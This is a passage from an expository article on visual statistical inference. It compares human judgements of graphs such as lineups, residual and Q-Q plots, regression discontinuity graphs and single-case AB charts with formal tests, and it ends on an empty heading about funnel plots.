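The wording of the question also affects which plot viewers pick. Buja and colleagues show this with data on the wages of male high school dropouts. Each plot has three smoothed curves, one per racial group, showing wages against years of work experience, and the null plots come from shuffling the race labels. At the right-hand edge, there are few data and the curves diverge wildly, more so in some null plots than in the real one. A viewer who looked for the most different plot would probably choose one of those null plots. The researchers therefore told viewers to pay particular attention to the areas with more data, where the real plot stands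 out because the curve for Black workers flattens after about six years and never catches up with the other two.

Buja and colleagues ask whether such a hint should count towards the false positive rate. If someone writes the hint before seeing the real data, it doesn't raise that rate, because it cannot favour the real plot when the null hypothesis is true. If they write it after noticing the flat curve, it does favour the real plot, and the 1/m guarantee no longer holds.

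In *Clusters Beat Trend!?*, VanderPlas and Hofmann (2017) studied competing patterns by putting two target plots into each lineup, one with clusters and one with a trend. According to Long and Kay's summary in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, viewers chose the cluster plot more often when colours, shapes or ellipses marked the groups, and the trend plot more often when the display had a trend line or an error band. Viewers had only one pick, so someone who passed over the trend may have seen it but found the clusters more striking. In an ordinary lineup, an accidental cluster in a null plot can draw picks away from a real trend in the same way.

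### Separating sensitivity from bias

In a 2024 position paper, Long and Kay raise a more basic objection to using lineups to study people. An ordinary lineup always contains the real plot, and the viewer has to choose one of the plots. The researcher therefore learns how often viewers find a pattern that is there, but not how often they would report one that isn't, and calculating their sensitivity requires both rates.

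Khairi Reda and Danielle Szafir supplied both in an experiment on whether rainbow colour scales make people see false differences between maps of numerical data. Fifty-nine online workers each judged 96 lineups of four maps, using four colour scales: shades of blue, a blue-to-red scale called cool-warm, a multi-hue scale called viridis, and a rainbow. In half the lineups, one map came from a different statistical model than the other three. In the rest, all four came from the same model, and viewers could answer that they saw no difference.

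Long and Kay reanalysed the 5,664 answers with signal detection theory. They measured sensitivity by the same index as in the example of Ana and Ben. For response bias they used the criterion, which combines the hit rate (how often a viewer reports a difference when there is one) with the false alarm rate (how often she reports one when there is none):

c = −½ × (normal score of the hit rate + normal score of the false alarm rate)

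A negative c means the viewer leans towards reporting a difference, and a positive c means she leans towards reporting "no difference". One participant reported a difference in 36 of the 48 lineups that had one and in 15 of the 48 that did not. Her sensitivity was 1.16 and her criterion was −0.09, which is close to neutral.

Her results with the cool-warm and rainbow colour scales show why false alarms matter. With each scale, she reported a difference in 10 of the 12 lineups that contained one, so the scales would have looked equal without the all-alike lineups. But she also reported a difference in 5 of the 12 all-alike lineups with cool-warm and 3 of the 12 with the rainbow, so her sensitivity was 1.18 with cool-warm and 1.64 with the rainbow. Twelve lineups are too few to say much about one person, so Long and Kay also fitted a model to all 59 participants together.

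In that model, the average participant was most sensitive with the rainbow and least sensitive with the blues. The average participant also leaned slightly towards "no difference" with every scale except cool-warm, which brought responses closest to neutral and had a higher false alarm rate. So the rainbow did not cause more false discoveries, which agrees with Reda and Szafir's own analysis. Participants who were equally good at seeing differences could still differ in bias. Two of them had similar sensitivity with three of the four scales, but one mostly answered "no difference" and the other mostly chose a map, although both had been told that half of the lineups contained no difference.

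One weakness of the reanalysis is that Long and Kay count the choice of any map as a report of a difference, so a viewer who chose the wrong map still scored a hit. Their index measures whether people noticed a difference, not whether they could identify which map differed. They also assume that the internal evidence varies equally with and without a real difference, and had no confidence ratings to check this.

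The lineup is still valid as a significance test despite their criticism. Every viewer, eager or cautious, must choose exactly one of 20 plots, and has a 1/20 chance of picking the real one if the null hypothesis is true. Favouring certain positions reduces the test's power, but it doesn't produce extra false positives because the real plot is placed at random. The criticism applies when researchers use lineups to judge how well people read graphs or which design is better. For those uses, Long and Kay recommend adding a "no difference" option, lineups without a real difference, rewards for accurate answers, and confidence ratings.

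### The choice of null model

A common objection is that a lineup's usefulness depends on the quality of its null model. When viewers pick the real plot, they show that it differs visibly from the null plots, but the difference may not matter.

Implausible null hypotheses are a particular problem for maps. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Map Line-ups*, present six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one real and five simulated under the hypothesis that the numbers in different places are independent. A viewer who finds the real map has evidence of spatial dependence. But few geographers would have believed in independence, because neighbouring places usually resemble each other in age, income and much else. Roger Beecham and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed null maps in which neighbouring areas resemble each other to a realistic degree, so that picking the real map gives evidence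 about its particular pattern.

The American kidney cancer map shows extreme rates in thinly populated counties. If an analyst made the null maps by shuffling the rates among all counties, extreme values would appear in large and small counties alike. Viewers could then pick out the real map because its extreme rates are in the small counties, even if the underlying risk were the same everywhere. The SISBID slides list this kind of mistake as a danger, because null data should match the original sample in everything except the effect that the null hypothesis rules out. Here the analyst should simulate deaths at one common rate, using each county's actual population.

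The slides also use American tuberculosis cases by sex, age and year to show how a better null hypothesis can make the test more specific. If the null data give men and women equal numbers of cases, the real plot stands out because men account for 68% of them. A second version simulates the null data using men's actual overall share, so a viewer who still picks the real plot must have noticed that the share differs between ages or years.

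Formal tests depend on a null model too, and Li and colleagues compare stating the null hypothesis for a lineup to knowing the sampling distribution of a test statistic. But a flawed null model is more likely to affect a lineup. A t-test for a correlation responds mainly to the slope, while a viewer may respond to any feature of the plot, including rounding or an outlier that the null model failed to reproduce.

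The same openness lets viewers explain what they saw. In the London lineups, viewers who gave "spread" as their reason picked the real plot 24% of the time, while those who gave "asymmetry" picked it 6% of the time. This fits the idea that the slopes varied too much for the null model. Loy and colleagues also used the reasons to find people who had misunderstood the task. In a lineup of plots where points near a straight line indicate a normal distribution, some viewers chose a plot because its points were closest to the line.

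A realistic null model can also keep viewers from mistaking artefacts for real effects. Loy and colleagues plotted the variability of measurements for 66 hepatitis patients, sorted from the least variable patient to the most. Sorting makes any such plot look as if variability differs between patients, even when it does not. The null plots were sorted too, so they had the same shape. Viewers had to look for something beyond that shape, and 49 of 73 still picked the real plot.

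An analyst who rejects one null model can build a better one and test again. After the first London lineup, Loy and colleagues let the slopes vary between schools and simulated new null plots from the revised model. None of the 64 viewers of the new lineup picked the real plot. Results varied across four more sets of null plots, and in one set 11 of 76 picks were of the real plot, but the combined p-value was 0.42, so the test did not reject the revised model. No viewer took part in both tests, because someone who had seen the real plot in the first lineup might have recognised it in the second.

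## Viewers compared with formal tests on regression and normality plots

A lineup and a formal test can both be set to a false positive rate of 5%, so a researcher can simulate data with a known pattern, apply both methods to the same datasets, and count how often each detects the pattern. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) did this in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* for regression effects normally assessed with a t-test. Later studies made the same comparison for tests of whether a regression model fits and whether a sample is normal, and their results partly conflict.

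### Three experiments with the t-test

The 2013 study used simulated data from regressions with one or two predictors, and online workers judged the lineups. In the first experiment, the predictor divided the data into two groups. Each panel showed a box plot for each group, and viewers picked the panel with the biggest vertical difference between the groups. The second experiment used scatterplots with the fitted line drawn in, and viewers picked the steepest slope. The third asked the same question about scatterplots without a line, using data that the researchers had contaminated to violate the t-test's assumptions. Majumder and colleagues explain in their 2014 paper that they needed such specific questions to compare the two methods. A viewer who looks for "the most different" plot may respond to features that a t-test ignores.

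With clean data, viewers had about as much power as the conventional test, and more when the effect was large. With contaminated data, they had much more power than the test. Majumder and colleagues also suspected that a few "super-visual" people could outperform the test even on the hardest lineups.

The exercise and sleep example shows how contamination can severely weaken a t-test. Suppose sleep has a standard deviation of 1.2 hours among the 30 adults, and someone types 17 hours instead of 7 for a person with average exercise and sleep. The correlation drops from 0.40 to 0.22 and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.24. A viewer sees one stray point above 29 others that still slope upward. But a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, would change much less. The researchers in the third experiment deliberately broke the test's assumptions, and a robust method would have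 been harder for viewers to beat.

The visual test's advantage at large effects is odd because the t-test, when its assumptions hold, has the highest power of any unbiased test with the same false positive rate. A test is unbiased if it rejects at least as often when there is an effect as when there is none. The visual test's real false positive rate may have been above 5%, which could explain the advantage. According to the *Appendix to “A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests”*, the 2013 study computed its p-values from the binomial formula, which overstates significance when several people judge the same lineup.

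*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* reports that power also rose with the number of viewers, and adds that nobody would use a lineup in practice when a classical test is adequate.

### Residual plots and the tests that compete with them

Analysts usually check a regression by plotting the residuals against the fitted values. If a straight line describes how sleep depends on exercise, the residuals form an even band around zero. A bend in the band means the true relationship is curved. A band that widens or narrows means the errors have unequal variance (heteroskedasticity), which makes the usual standard errors unreliable.

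Formal tests exist for both defects. James Ramsey's 1969 RESET is a test for curvature. The analyst refits the regression with the square, cube and fourth power of the fitted values as extra predictors, and tests whether their coefficients are all zero. If a straight line is adequate, the extra terms should improve the fit no more than chance would.

Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan's 1979 test checks for unequal variance. The analyst regresses the squared residuals on the original predictors. If the variance is constant, the predictors should be unrelated to the size of the squared residuals. In a common version with one predictor, the test statistic is n × R², where R² is the share of the variation in the squared residuals that the predictor explains. The test rejects constant variance at the 0.05 level when this statistic exceeds 3.84, so with 50 points an R² of about 8% is enough.

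Li and colleagues compared these tests with the judgments of 443 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The participants made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. Of these lineups, 36 had no defect and were used to calibrate the p-values. Each of the others had one plot from a faulty regression and 19 null plots made by residual rotation. Participants picked the plot or plots that differed most, or none, and gave their reasons. The curves omitted from the regressions had the shape of a U, an S, an M or three U's in a row. The unequal variances made a triangle that opened to the left or right, or a "butterfly", narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. The researchers also varied the noise, the sample size (50, 100 or 300) and the distribution of the fitted values.

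To put such different defects on one scale, they measured effect size by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the residuals' actual distribution with the one they would have if the model were right. For an omitted curve it reduces to

E = ½ × Σ (μᵢ² / vᵢ)

where μᵢ is the average residual that the curve produces at point i, and vᵢ is the variance that the residual would have under the correct model. Doubling the height of the curve makes E four times as large, and doubling the number of points roughly doubles it.

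The main comparison used the 279 lineups with evenly spread fitted values, each of which 11 people judged.

| Defect | Lineups | Rejected by the formal test | Rejected by viewers | Rejected by viewers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linearity (RESET) | 144 | 69% | 32% | 0 |
| Unequal variance (Breusch-Pagan) | 135 | 76% | 56% | 1 |

The formal tests detected nearly everything that the viewers detected, and much more. The RESET test tended to reject once the natural log of E reached about 2, and the viewers once it reached about 3.25. E therefore had to be about 3.5 times as large for the viewers to reject, which corresponds to a curve nearly twice as tall with the same noise.

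The one lineup that only the viewers rejected showed a butterfly shape with 50 points and very unequal variance. The standard deviation of the errors was about 11 times as large at the edges as in the middle, according to the variance formula in the appendix. The visual p-value was 0.026 and the Breusch-Pagan p-value was 0.056. Li and colleagues suspect that the test missed the unequal variance because of the small sample and a few outliers. The shape probably doesn't explain the miss, because the test was generally better at detecting butterflies than triangles. Both p-values were close to 0.05, so the test missed the unequal variance only narrowly.

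Viewers did not need to know which defect to look for, whereas each formal test was powerful only against the defect it was designed for. The RESET test lost much of its power on the triple U, a polynomial of degree 18, because it used powers only up to four. Li and colleagues found that using powers up to six would restore most of the loss without reducing power on simpler curves, but an analyst has to choose the powers before knowing the shape. A rejection can also suggest the wrong defect. In one of their examples, the Breusch-Pagan test rejected a plot whose only defect was a curve missing from the model, and an analyst who trusted the test might have corrected the variance without adding the curve.

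It would have been fairer to compare the viewers with a combination of tests. An analyst could run RESET to detect non-linearity and Breusch-Pagan to detect heteroskedasticity, each at the 0.025 level, which keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%. Li and colleagues mentioned this approach but did not compare it with the lineups.

### Why a stricter significance level does not reproduce the viewers' decisions

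Lowering the tests' significance level did not make them reject exactly the same plots as viewers, as it would have if viewers were simply more cautious. The researchers reduced the level from 0.05 to 0.01, 0.001 and below. At very strict levels, viewers had rejected nearly every plot that the tests rejected, but the tests did not reject many of the plots that viewers had. The two came close to agreeing at some levels for non-linearity, but the mismatch was worse for unequal variance.

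Changing a test's significance level moves its cut-off but does not change how it ranks the plots, and viewers rank them differently. Viewers detected the triangle that widens to the right slightly more often than its mirror image, although the Breusch-Pagan test treated the two alike. The distribution of the fitted values greatly affected the power of the formal tests but had little effect on that of the viewers, except that unequal variance was harder to see when few points lay at the extremes.

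Some of the disagreement must also be due to chance, since viewers could reach a different decision if shown a second lineup of the same data. No significance level could therefore make the formal test always agree with them.

### Whether the tests are too sensitive

Li and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are "too sensitive" because they reject models for defects too small to matter. Every lineup in the table contained a real defect, so none of the rejections was a false alarm. They quote the statistician George Box, who wrote that since all models are wrong, a scientist must be alert to what is "importantly wrong".

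This is the distinction between statistical and practical significance. With enough data, a test will detect a bend in the sleep data that changes nobody's predicted sleep by more than a minute, and an analyst who abandoned the straight line because of it would gain nothing. The complaint is reasonable in principle, but it needs a standard for which defects matter, and the experiment did not provide an independent one. Li and colleagues looked at example residual plots of increasing effect size and judged that the curvature became a serious problem only when the log of E reached about 3 or 3.5. The viewers' threshold of 3.25 falls in that range, but this shows only that the two groups agree about what is visible in the plots.

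There are also reasons to doubt that visibility measures importance, one being that visibility depends on the sample size. In the researchers' illustration, an S-shaped curve with a fixed amount of noise is clearly visible with 300 points but not with 50 or 100, although the straight line's predictions are off by about the same amount in all three cases. People criticise formal tests for rejecting plots with trivial defects when the sample is large, and viewers do this too, although only at larger sample sizes than the tests. Visibility also depends on the number of viewers. The appendix reports that power rose as more people judged each lineup, so 50 viewers would presumably have rejected more plots than 11 did, even though the defects were no more important.

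Unequal variance that is obvious in a plot can distort a test less than unequal variance that is harder to see. Suppose that the true slope is zero, the predictor is evenly spread, and the sample is large. With the strongest triangle in the experiment, the errors at the wide end have a standard deviation 16 times that at the narrow end, which is very easy to see. Yet the calculated false positive rate for the ordinary test of the slope is only about 7%, instead of the intended 5%. With a mild butterfly, whose edges have only 1.7 times the standard deviation of the middle, the rate is about 9%. The butterfly raises the rate more because points at both ends have the most influence on the slope, and those points have the noisiest errors.

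For prediction, the order is reversed, and the triangle is more harmful than the mild butterfly. An analyst who assumes constant variance would give everyone a 95% prediction interval of roughly the same width. That interval would contain about 74% of new outcomes at the wide end of the triangle and about 86% at the edges of the mild butterfly. Whether a defect matters therefore depends on what the analyst wants from the regression, which can't be determined by viewing the residuals or running a Breusch-Pagan test on them.

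An experiment could settle the dispute for a given purpose. Researchers would simulate regressions with each defect and record the harm, such as the error in predictions, the false positive rate for the slope, or how often a 95% confidence interval misses the true value. They would set a limit on acceptable harm in advance and measure how well viewers and formal tests separate the regressions that exceed it from those that don't. The tests would be too sensitive if most of their extra rejections were of regressions below the limit. Li and colleagues say that many of these rejections involve departures that would not affect later analysis, but they did not measure this, and they leave it to further work to determine how much departure is too much.

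To replace the tests, viewers would also have to avoid false alarms. Loy and colleagues showed other statisticians four residual plots from mixed-effects models, which are regressions for grouped data. They concluded from the discussions that all four plots could be taken as evidence of a faulty model, although only one model had a real problem. The patterns in the other three plots came from the fitting procedure. Those statisticians had no null plots beside the real ones, so the lineup may explain much of the caution of Li's viewers.

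### Normality judged by eye

In studies of normality, viewers have sometimes done better than formal tests and sometimes worse. These studies mostly use the quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot, in which the analyst sorts the sample and plots each value against the value expected at that rank in a normal sample. Normal data lie close to a straight line. If the distribution has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal one, the points bend away from the line at both ends.

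Adam Loy, Lendie Follett and Heike Hofmann tested viewers on normality plots in *Variations of Q-Q Plots*. They drew 24 samples of 20 to 75 values from t-distributions, which look like the normal curve but have heavier tails. The viewers were 674 online workers, who judged ten lineups each. They rejected normality for 12 of the 24 samples. The Shapiro-Wilk test, the strongest of the formal tests, rejected it for 8, the Anderson-Darling and Lilliefors tests for 5 each, and the Cramér-von Mises test for 4.

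Viewers rejected more samples than the Shapiro-Wilk test, but the difference could be due to chance. The two methods agreed on 18 samples, viewers alone rejected five, and the test alone rejected one. If both had the same power, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for the viewers' advantage over the Anderson-Darling test is stronger, since viewers rejected all five samples that test rejected and seven more.

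Loy, Follett and Hofmann attribute the difference to how each method estimates the spread of the normal distribution. Most formal tests use the ordinary standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate until the normal curve is wide enough to include them. For their null plots, the researchers estimated the spread from the middle half of the data, which extreme values hardly affect, so the heavy tails stood out. In one lineup, 23 of 26 viewers picked a sample with a Shapiro-Wilk p-value of 0.23. When the researchers redrew the lineup with null plots based on the ordinary standard deviation, they thought the sample no longer stood out, but they did not test this on viewers.

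This explanation fits the Anderson-Darling and Lilliefors tests better than the Shapiro-Wilk test. The Shapiro-Wilk statistic compares an estimate of spread from the slope of the Q-Q plot with the ordinary standard deviation, so an inflated standard deviation counts as evidence against normality.

Estimating the spread from the middle half of the sample may also raise the visual test's false positive rate above 5%. In a normal sample of 20 values, this estimate is typically off by about a quarter. When it is too low, the null plots have too little spread, and a normal sample can stand out because its ends reach further. This problem could not show up in the study because none of its real samples came from a normal distribution.

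Bishara, Li and Conley (2021), in *Informal versus formal judgment of statistical models*, measured both kinds of error and found that formal tests did better in all four of their experiments. In the first two, students saw one graph at a time and rated how sure they were that the sample came from a normal population, as half of the samples did. The students had at least 320 practice trials with feedback, which analysts don't get with real data, before the final 80 trials.

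The researchers scored viewers and tests by the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on the threshold for calling a sample non-normal. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-normal sample is rated less normal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the heights of histogram bars with those expected from a normal curve, was the weakest formal test in every experiment.

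| Viewers and display | Viewers' AUC | Pearson chi-squared | Shapiro-Wilk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, histograms, 60 values | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Students, Q-Q plots, 60 values | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Students, Q-Q plots with a fixed diagonal line, 60 values | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Students, realistic data, 30 values | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Students, realistic data, 120 values | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
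| Three experts, realistic data, 30 values | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Three experts, realistic data, 120 values | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The three experts had doctorates in statistics or research methods. Their results varied widely, from 0.73 to 0.90 with 30 values and from 0.78 to 0.93 with 120, and three people are too few to show how experts do in general.

Bishara and colleagues scored individuals who saw a single plot, while Loy, Follett and Hofmann combined the choices of many people who could compare the real plot with 19 null plots. Combining choices cancels out much of the random error in individual judgements, and the null plots show how far normal samples stray from the line. The lineup study's alternatives to normality were all symmetric distributions with heavy tails, while the students also saw skewed and light-tailed distributions.

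The robust estimate of spread probably does not by itself explain the viewers' success in the lineup study. In the first experiment by Bishara and colleagues, the line on the Q-Q plots also depended only on the middle half of the data, and the students still did worse than every formal test. To test whether pooling and null plots explain that success, researchers could run lineups that include normal samples and score groups of viewers on both kinds of error.

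### Normal enough for a t-test

In their third and fourth experiments, Bishara and colleagues used an outside standard, which the residual study lacked. An analyst comparing two groups often checks normality to choose between a t-test and the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and does not assume normality. The researchers therefore counted a population as normal enough if the t-test had more power to detect a difference between the groups, and as non-normal if the rank test did. They took the population shapes from published psychology and education data.

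By this standard, the Shapiro-Wilk test was too sensitive with large samples. With 120 values and the usual 0.05 threshold, it led to the more powerful follow-up test for 73% of the samples, while the students' judgments did so for 79%. With a threshold of 0.0002, the Shapiro-Wilk test did so for 87%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the threshold on the same samples they scored. The test also had a higher AUC than the students, 0.93 against 0.82, and the AUC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold.

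A stricter threshold thus helped here, although it failed to reproduce the viewers' decisions in the residual study. The studies had different goals, because Li and colleagues asked whether the tests could be made to agree with people, while Bishara and colleagues asked whether people or the tests made the better choice.

Bishara and colleagues reviewed 20 popular statistics textbooks. Eight gave specific advice on judging normality, and all eight recommended looking at a graph, while five described a formal test. Some warned that formal tests reject normality too easily in large samples. Bishara and colleagues reply that a person looking at a Q-Q plot still has to decide how close to the line is close enough, and that judging by eye only hides this decision. Judging by eye also lets a researcher inspect the plot more severely after a disappointing main result than after a good one. With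 a formal test she can choose the threshold beforehand, though nobody has a general rule for choosing it.

Formal tests led to better choices of follow-up test, but this made little difference to the final analysis. With 120 values, the follow-up tests had an average power of 0.827 when students chose them and 0.829 to 0.833 when the choice was based on formal tests. The t-test and the rank test differed in power by only 0.086 on average, so even a wrong choice usually had little effect on power. Bishara and colleagues expect larger differences when an analyst has to choose between less similar models or when several assumptions fail at once.

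## Viewers compared with formal procedures on graphs used in economics, psychology and medicine

Analysts use residual and normality plots to help choose a model, but in some fields researchers also judge a study's main finding by eye. Economists look for a jump in a graph to decide whether a policy had an effect, behaviour analysts decide from one person's chart whether a treatment worked, and medical reviewers use funnel plots to judge whether unfavourable studies have gone unpublished.

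### Jumps at a policy threshold

Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 70 on an exam. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are much alike, so a jump in later earnings at 70 suggests that the scholarship raised earnings. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To draw the graph, the analyst divides the exam scores into bins, averages the earnings in each bin, and plots the averages against the bin midpoints. The viewer must judge whether the underlying curve jumps at 70 or merely rises or bends there.

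The usual formal procedures fit a straight line on each side of the threshold, using only applicants within a certain distance of it, called the bandwidth. If X is the distance of a score from 70, and D is 1 for applicants at or above 70 and 0 for the rest, the model is

outcome = a + b × X + τ × D + c × X × D + error

The null hypothesis is that the jump, τ, is zero. A wide bandwidth uses more data, but if the true curve bends, the two straight lines may not meet at the threshold even when there is no jump. Three common procedures handle this bias differently. The Imbens-Kalyanaraman (IK) procedure chooses a bandwidth and then makes no correction for the bias. The Calonico-Cattaneo-Titiunik (CCT) procedure estimates the bias, subtracts it, and widens the confidence interval because the bias estimate is uncertain. The Armstrong-Kolesár (AK) procedure allows for the worst bias that a curve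 of limited curvature could cause.

Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, compared viewers with all three. They drew 11 papers at random from 110 in leading economics journals, fitted smooth curves to the papers' data, removed any jump, and simulated new data with jumps of known size. They measured the jumps in units of σ, the standard deviation of the errors around the curve. If earnings vary around the curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, a jump of 0.324σ is $3,240.

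They first tested how the design of the graph affects lay viewers. Over four rounds, 1,243 people recruited through Cornell University each judged 11 graphs, two of which had no jump. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one style of graph. Viewers reported a jump in about 5% of the graphs without one when the bins were small and numerous, and in 20% to 25% when the bins were larger and fewer. They also missed fewer real jumps with the larger bins. The spacing of the bins, the scale of the vertical axis and a vertical line at the threshold made little difference.

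Fitted curves, which ten of the 11 original papers drew through the points, had a less consistent effect. With small bins and fitted curves, the false positive rate was 17.5% in one round and 5.2% in another, so Korting and colleagues conclude only that the curves make viewers' answers less predictable. They recommend small bins without fitted curves as a starting point. Most of the economists they surveyed preferred small bins with fitted curves and expected lay viewers to do best with that combination.

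Ninety-five experts, mostly economists, judged graphs in the recommended style, and the formal procedures analysed the same datasets at the 5% level. The table also includes a regression that uses the correct form of the curve, which an analyst with real data would not know.

| Method | False positives | Detected jumps of 0.324σ | Detected jumps, average over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.9% | 46.3% | 66.4% |
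| IK | 22.6% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| CCT | 13.2% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| AK | 5.8% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| Correct curve | 6.8% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The experts did about as well as AK, but AK has a theoretical guarantee on its false positive rate in large samples. The experts had far fewer false positives than IK. Their difference from CCT could be due to chance, and in a larger simulation CCT's false positive rate was 7.0%.

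IK and CCT detected more jumps partly because they rejected the null hypothesis more readily. Korting and colleagues removed this difference in response bias by raising the cut-off for the t-statistic from the usual 1.96 to 2.46 for IK and 2.28 for CCT, which lowered both procedures' false positive rates to that of the experts. The procedures then missed 5 to 10 percentage points more of the jumps, but still missed significantly fewer than the experts when the jumps were of moderate size. The formal procedures were therefore more sensitive on these datasets, although the researchers had chosen the new cut-offs using the same data. The experts were also worse than IK at estimating the size of a jump, with a larger typical error for all 11 kinds of data.

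Experts and procedures tended to miss the same jumps, but there was no clear sign that their false positives occurred on the same graphs. Accepting a jump only if an economist sees it and it is also significant under IK therefore led to few false positives. The rate was 2.6%, and the combined rule's power did not differ significantly from AK's at any size of jump. Korting and colleagues suggest that economists who informally applied both checks may have protected earlier research from the weaknesses of the formal procedures then in use.

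### Charts of one person's treatment

Behaviour analysts often study one person at a time. They might count a child's aggressive outbursts on each of ten days, move the child to a new classroom, and count for ten more days. The resulting chart, called an AB graph, has a baseline phase (A) and a treatment phase (B). The standard method in this field is visual inspection, in which a viewer judges from the graph whether the treatment changed the behaviour.

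Successive measurements on one person are often related. A child who sleeps badly on Monday may be irritable until Wednesday. A simple model of this serial dependence, or autocorrelation, is

v_t = a × v_(t−1) + e_t

where v_t is the deviation from the expected count on day t, e_t is that day's new random error, and a is the share of the previous day's deviation that persists. If a is 0.3, then 30% of an error remains after one day and 9% after two. A large error just after the treatment begins can therefore raise several points in a row and look like a lasting change.

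Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, asked 37 postgraduate students to judge 27 AB graphs with autocorrelations of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The students missed at most 22% of real effects, but their false positive rates ranged from 16% to 84% and rose with autocorrelation. These results contradicted the common assumption that visual analysts are cautious.

The 84% figure is unreliable. *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence* (Bishara, Peller and Galuska, 2021) explains that each condition had only one graph, and that the graph behind this figure also gives a false positive in a common statistical test. The paper also reports that the equation used to generate the graphs was flawed, because when there was autocorrelation it produced an average difference between the phases even without a treatment effect.

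Bishara and colleagues corrected the equation and repeated the experiment with 20 graphs per condition, 40 practice trials with feedback, and payment for accuracy. Among 50 online workers, an autocorrelation of 0.3 raised the false positive rate from 33% to 49%. When only answers of "definitely an effect" were counted, the rate rose from 9% to 20%. A formal test that estimates the autocorrelation and allows for it gave false positives on 2 of the 20 graphs in each condition, and on fewer than 5% of 10,000 simulated series. They compared this test with the viewers only on graphs without an effect, so the comparison covers false positives but not power.

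They suggest that viewers compare the average heights of the two phases and report an effect if the difference is large enough. This fits their numbers closely. Suppose a viewer uses a fixed cut-off that gives 33% false positives when the errors are independent. With the experiment's settings, the same cut-off would give about 47% at an autocorrelation of 0.3, because chance differences between the phases become larger. Stricter cut-offs that start at 20% and 9% would give 34% and 21%. The observed rates at the three levels of confidence were 49%, 34% and 20%. Viewers may instead have judged the difference relative to the scatter, which would give nearly the same answers on these graphs.

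Autocorrelation also reduced the viewers' sensitivity, lowering their area under the curve (AUC) from 0.75 to 0.67. The AUC of a rule that ranked the graphs perfectly by the difference in averages would also fall, from about 0.89 to 0.79, so the loss mostly reflects harder data. The extra false positives are more clearly the viewers' error, because the viewers did not require a larger difference when the points were autocorrelated.

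### Counting rules and machine learning

Wayne Fisher and colleagues proposed the dual-criteria method in 2003 as a simple aid. The analyst extends the baseline's mean and trend lines into the treatment phase and counts the points that lie above both. The conservative version first raises each line by a quarter of a standard deviation. To conclude that there was an effect, the analyst needs all five points above both lines when there are five treatment points, and at least eight when there are ten.

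If each treatment point independently had an even chance of lying above the lines, all five out of five would do so 3% of the time, and eight or more out of ten would do so 5% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because they share the same baseline. If three baseline points happen to be low, every later point is more likely to exceed their average. With three baseline points and only an average line, all five treatment points would lie above the line about 9% of the time by chance. The trend line and the raised lines help to offset this.

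*Machine learning to analyze single-case graphs* (Lanovaz and Hranchuk, 2021) compared the conservative rule with five behaviour analysts with doctoral-level certification and two trained models. All were tested on 1,024 simulated graphs, 640 of which contained an effect of one to five standard deviations. The models' only input was eight numbers per graph, the average, standard deviation, intercept and slope of each phase.

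The experts were right on 63% to 74% of the graphs, the conservative dual-criteria rule on 73%, and the two models on 77% and 81%. Two experts did hardly better than the 62.5% that answering "change" every time would have scored. The experts also differed greatly in response bias, which accuracy does not measure. One detected over 80% of the real changes but had a false positive rate above 40%, while another had the fewest false positives but missed the most changes. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 75% of the graphs, although all five taught in programmes that train behaviour analysts.

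The models had an advantage because Lanovaz and Hranchuk had trained them on 96,000 graphs from the same simulation, while the experts received no feedback. But that advantage does not explain all of the experts' errors. Making the data look more variable was equivalent to changing the vertical scale, so it did not change the evidence. It had no effect on the results of the rule or the models, but all five experts detected more changes in the graphs that looked more variable, and three of them made more false positives.

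An upward trend through both phases increased false positives for every expert and method, though less for the models and two of the experts. Autocorrelation had no significant effect on false positives in this study, but it was only 0.2, and each expert judged 192 graphs without an effect at each level of autocorrelation, so an increase of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

Agreement was higher on real data. In *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods* (Taylor and Lanovaz, 2022), five raters judged 198 AB graphs from clinical records. The raters agreed with one another on 84% of the graphs, with the conservative rule on 84%, and with a trained model on 85%. Real treatment effects are often large, which may explain the higher agreement. These figures do not measure accuracy, because nobody knows which of the treatments worked. In an experiment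 by Rader and colleagues, *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* (2024), 108 attentive doctoral-level analysts judged graphs that compare several conditions to find out what maintains a problem behaviour. They were right 63% of the time.

Researchers can also keep human judgement and still know the false positive rate. *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs* (2022) describes masked visual analysis, in which patients begin treatment at different times, in random order, and raters who do not know the order try to infer it from the charts. With four patients there are 24 possible orders, so raters would name the right one by chance 4.2% of the time. As in a lineup, the raters' skill affects the test's power but not its false positive rate.

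Many researchers still use visual inspection to choose which outcomes to analyse statistically. A 2026 trial of arm exercises for people with multiple sclerosis, *The Effects of In-Phase Bilateral Upper-Limb Exercises on Corticospinal Plasticity*, used statistical analysis to estimate effect sizes only for outcomes that had shown a substantial effect on visual inspection. Estimates made after such selection will be too large on average, because chance makes some effects look large enough to be selected.

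### Funnel plots and missing studies

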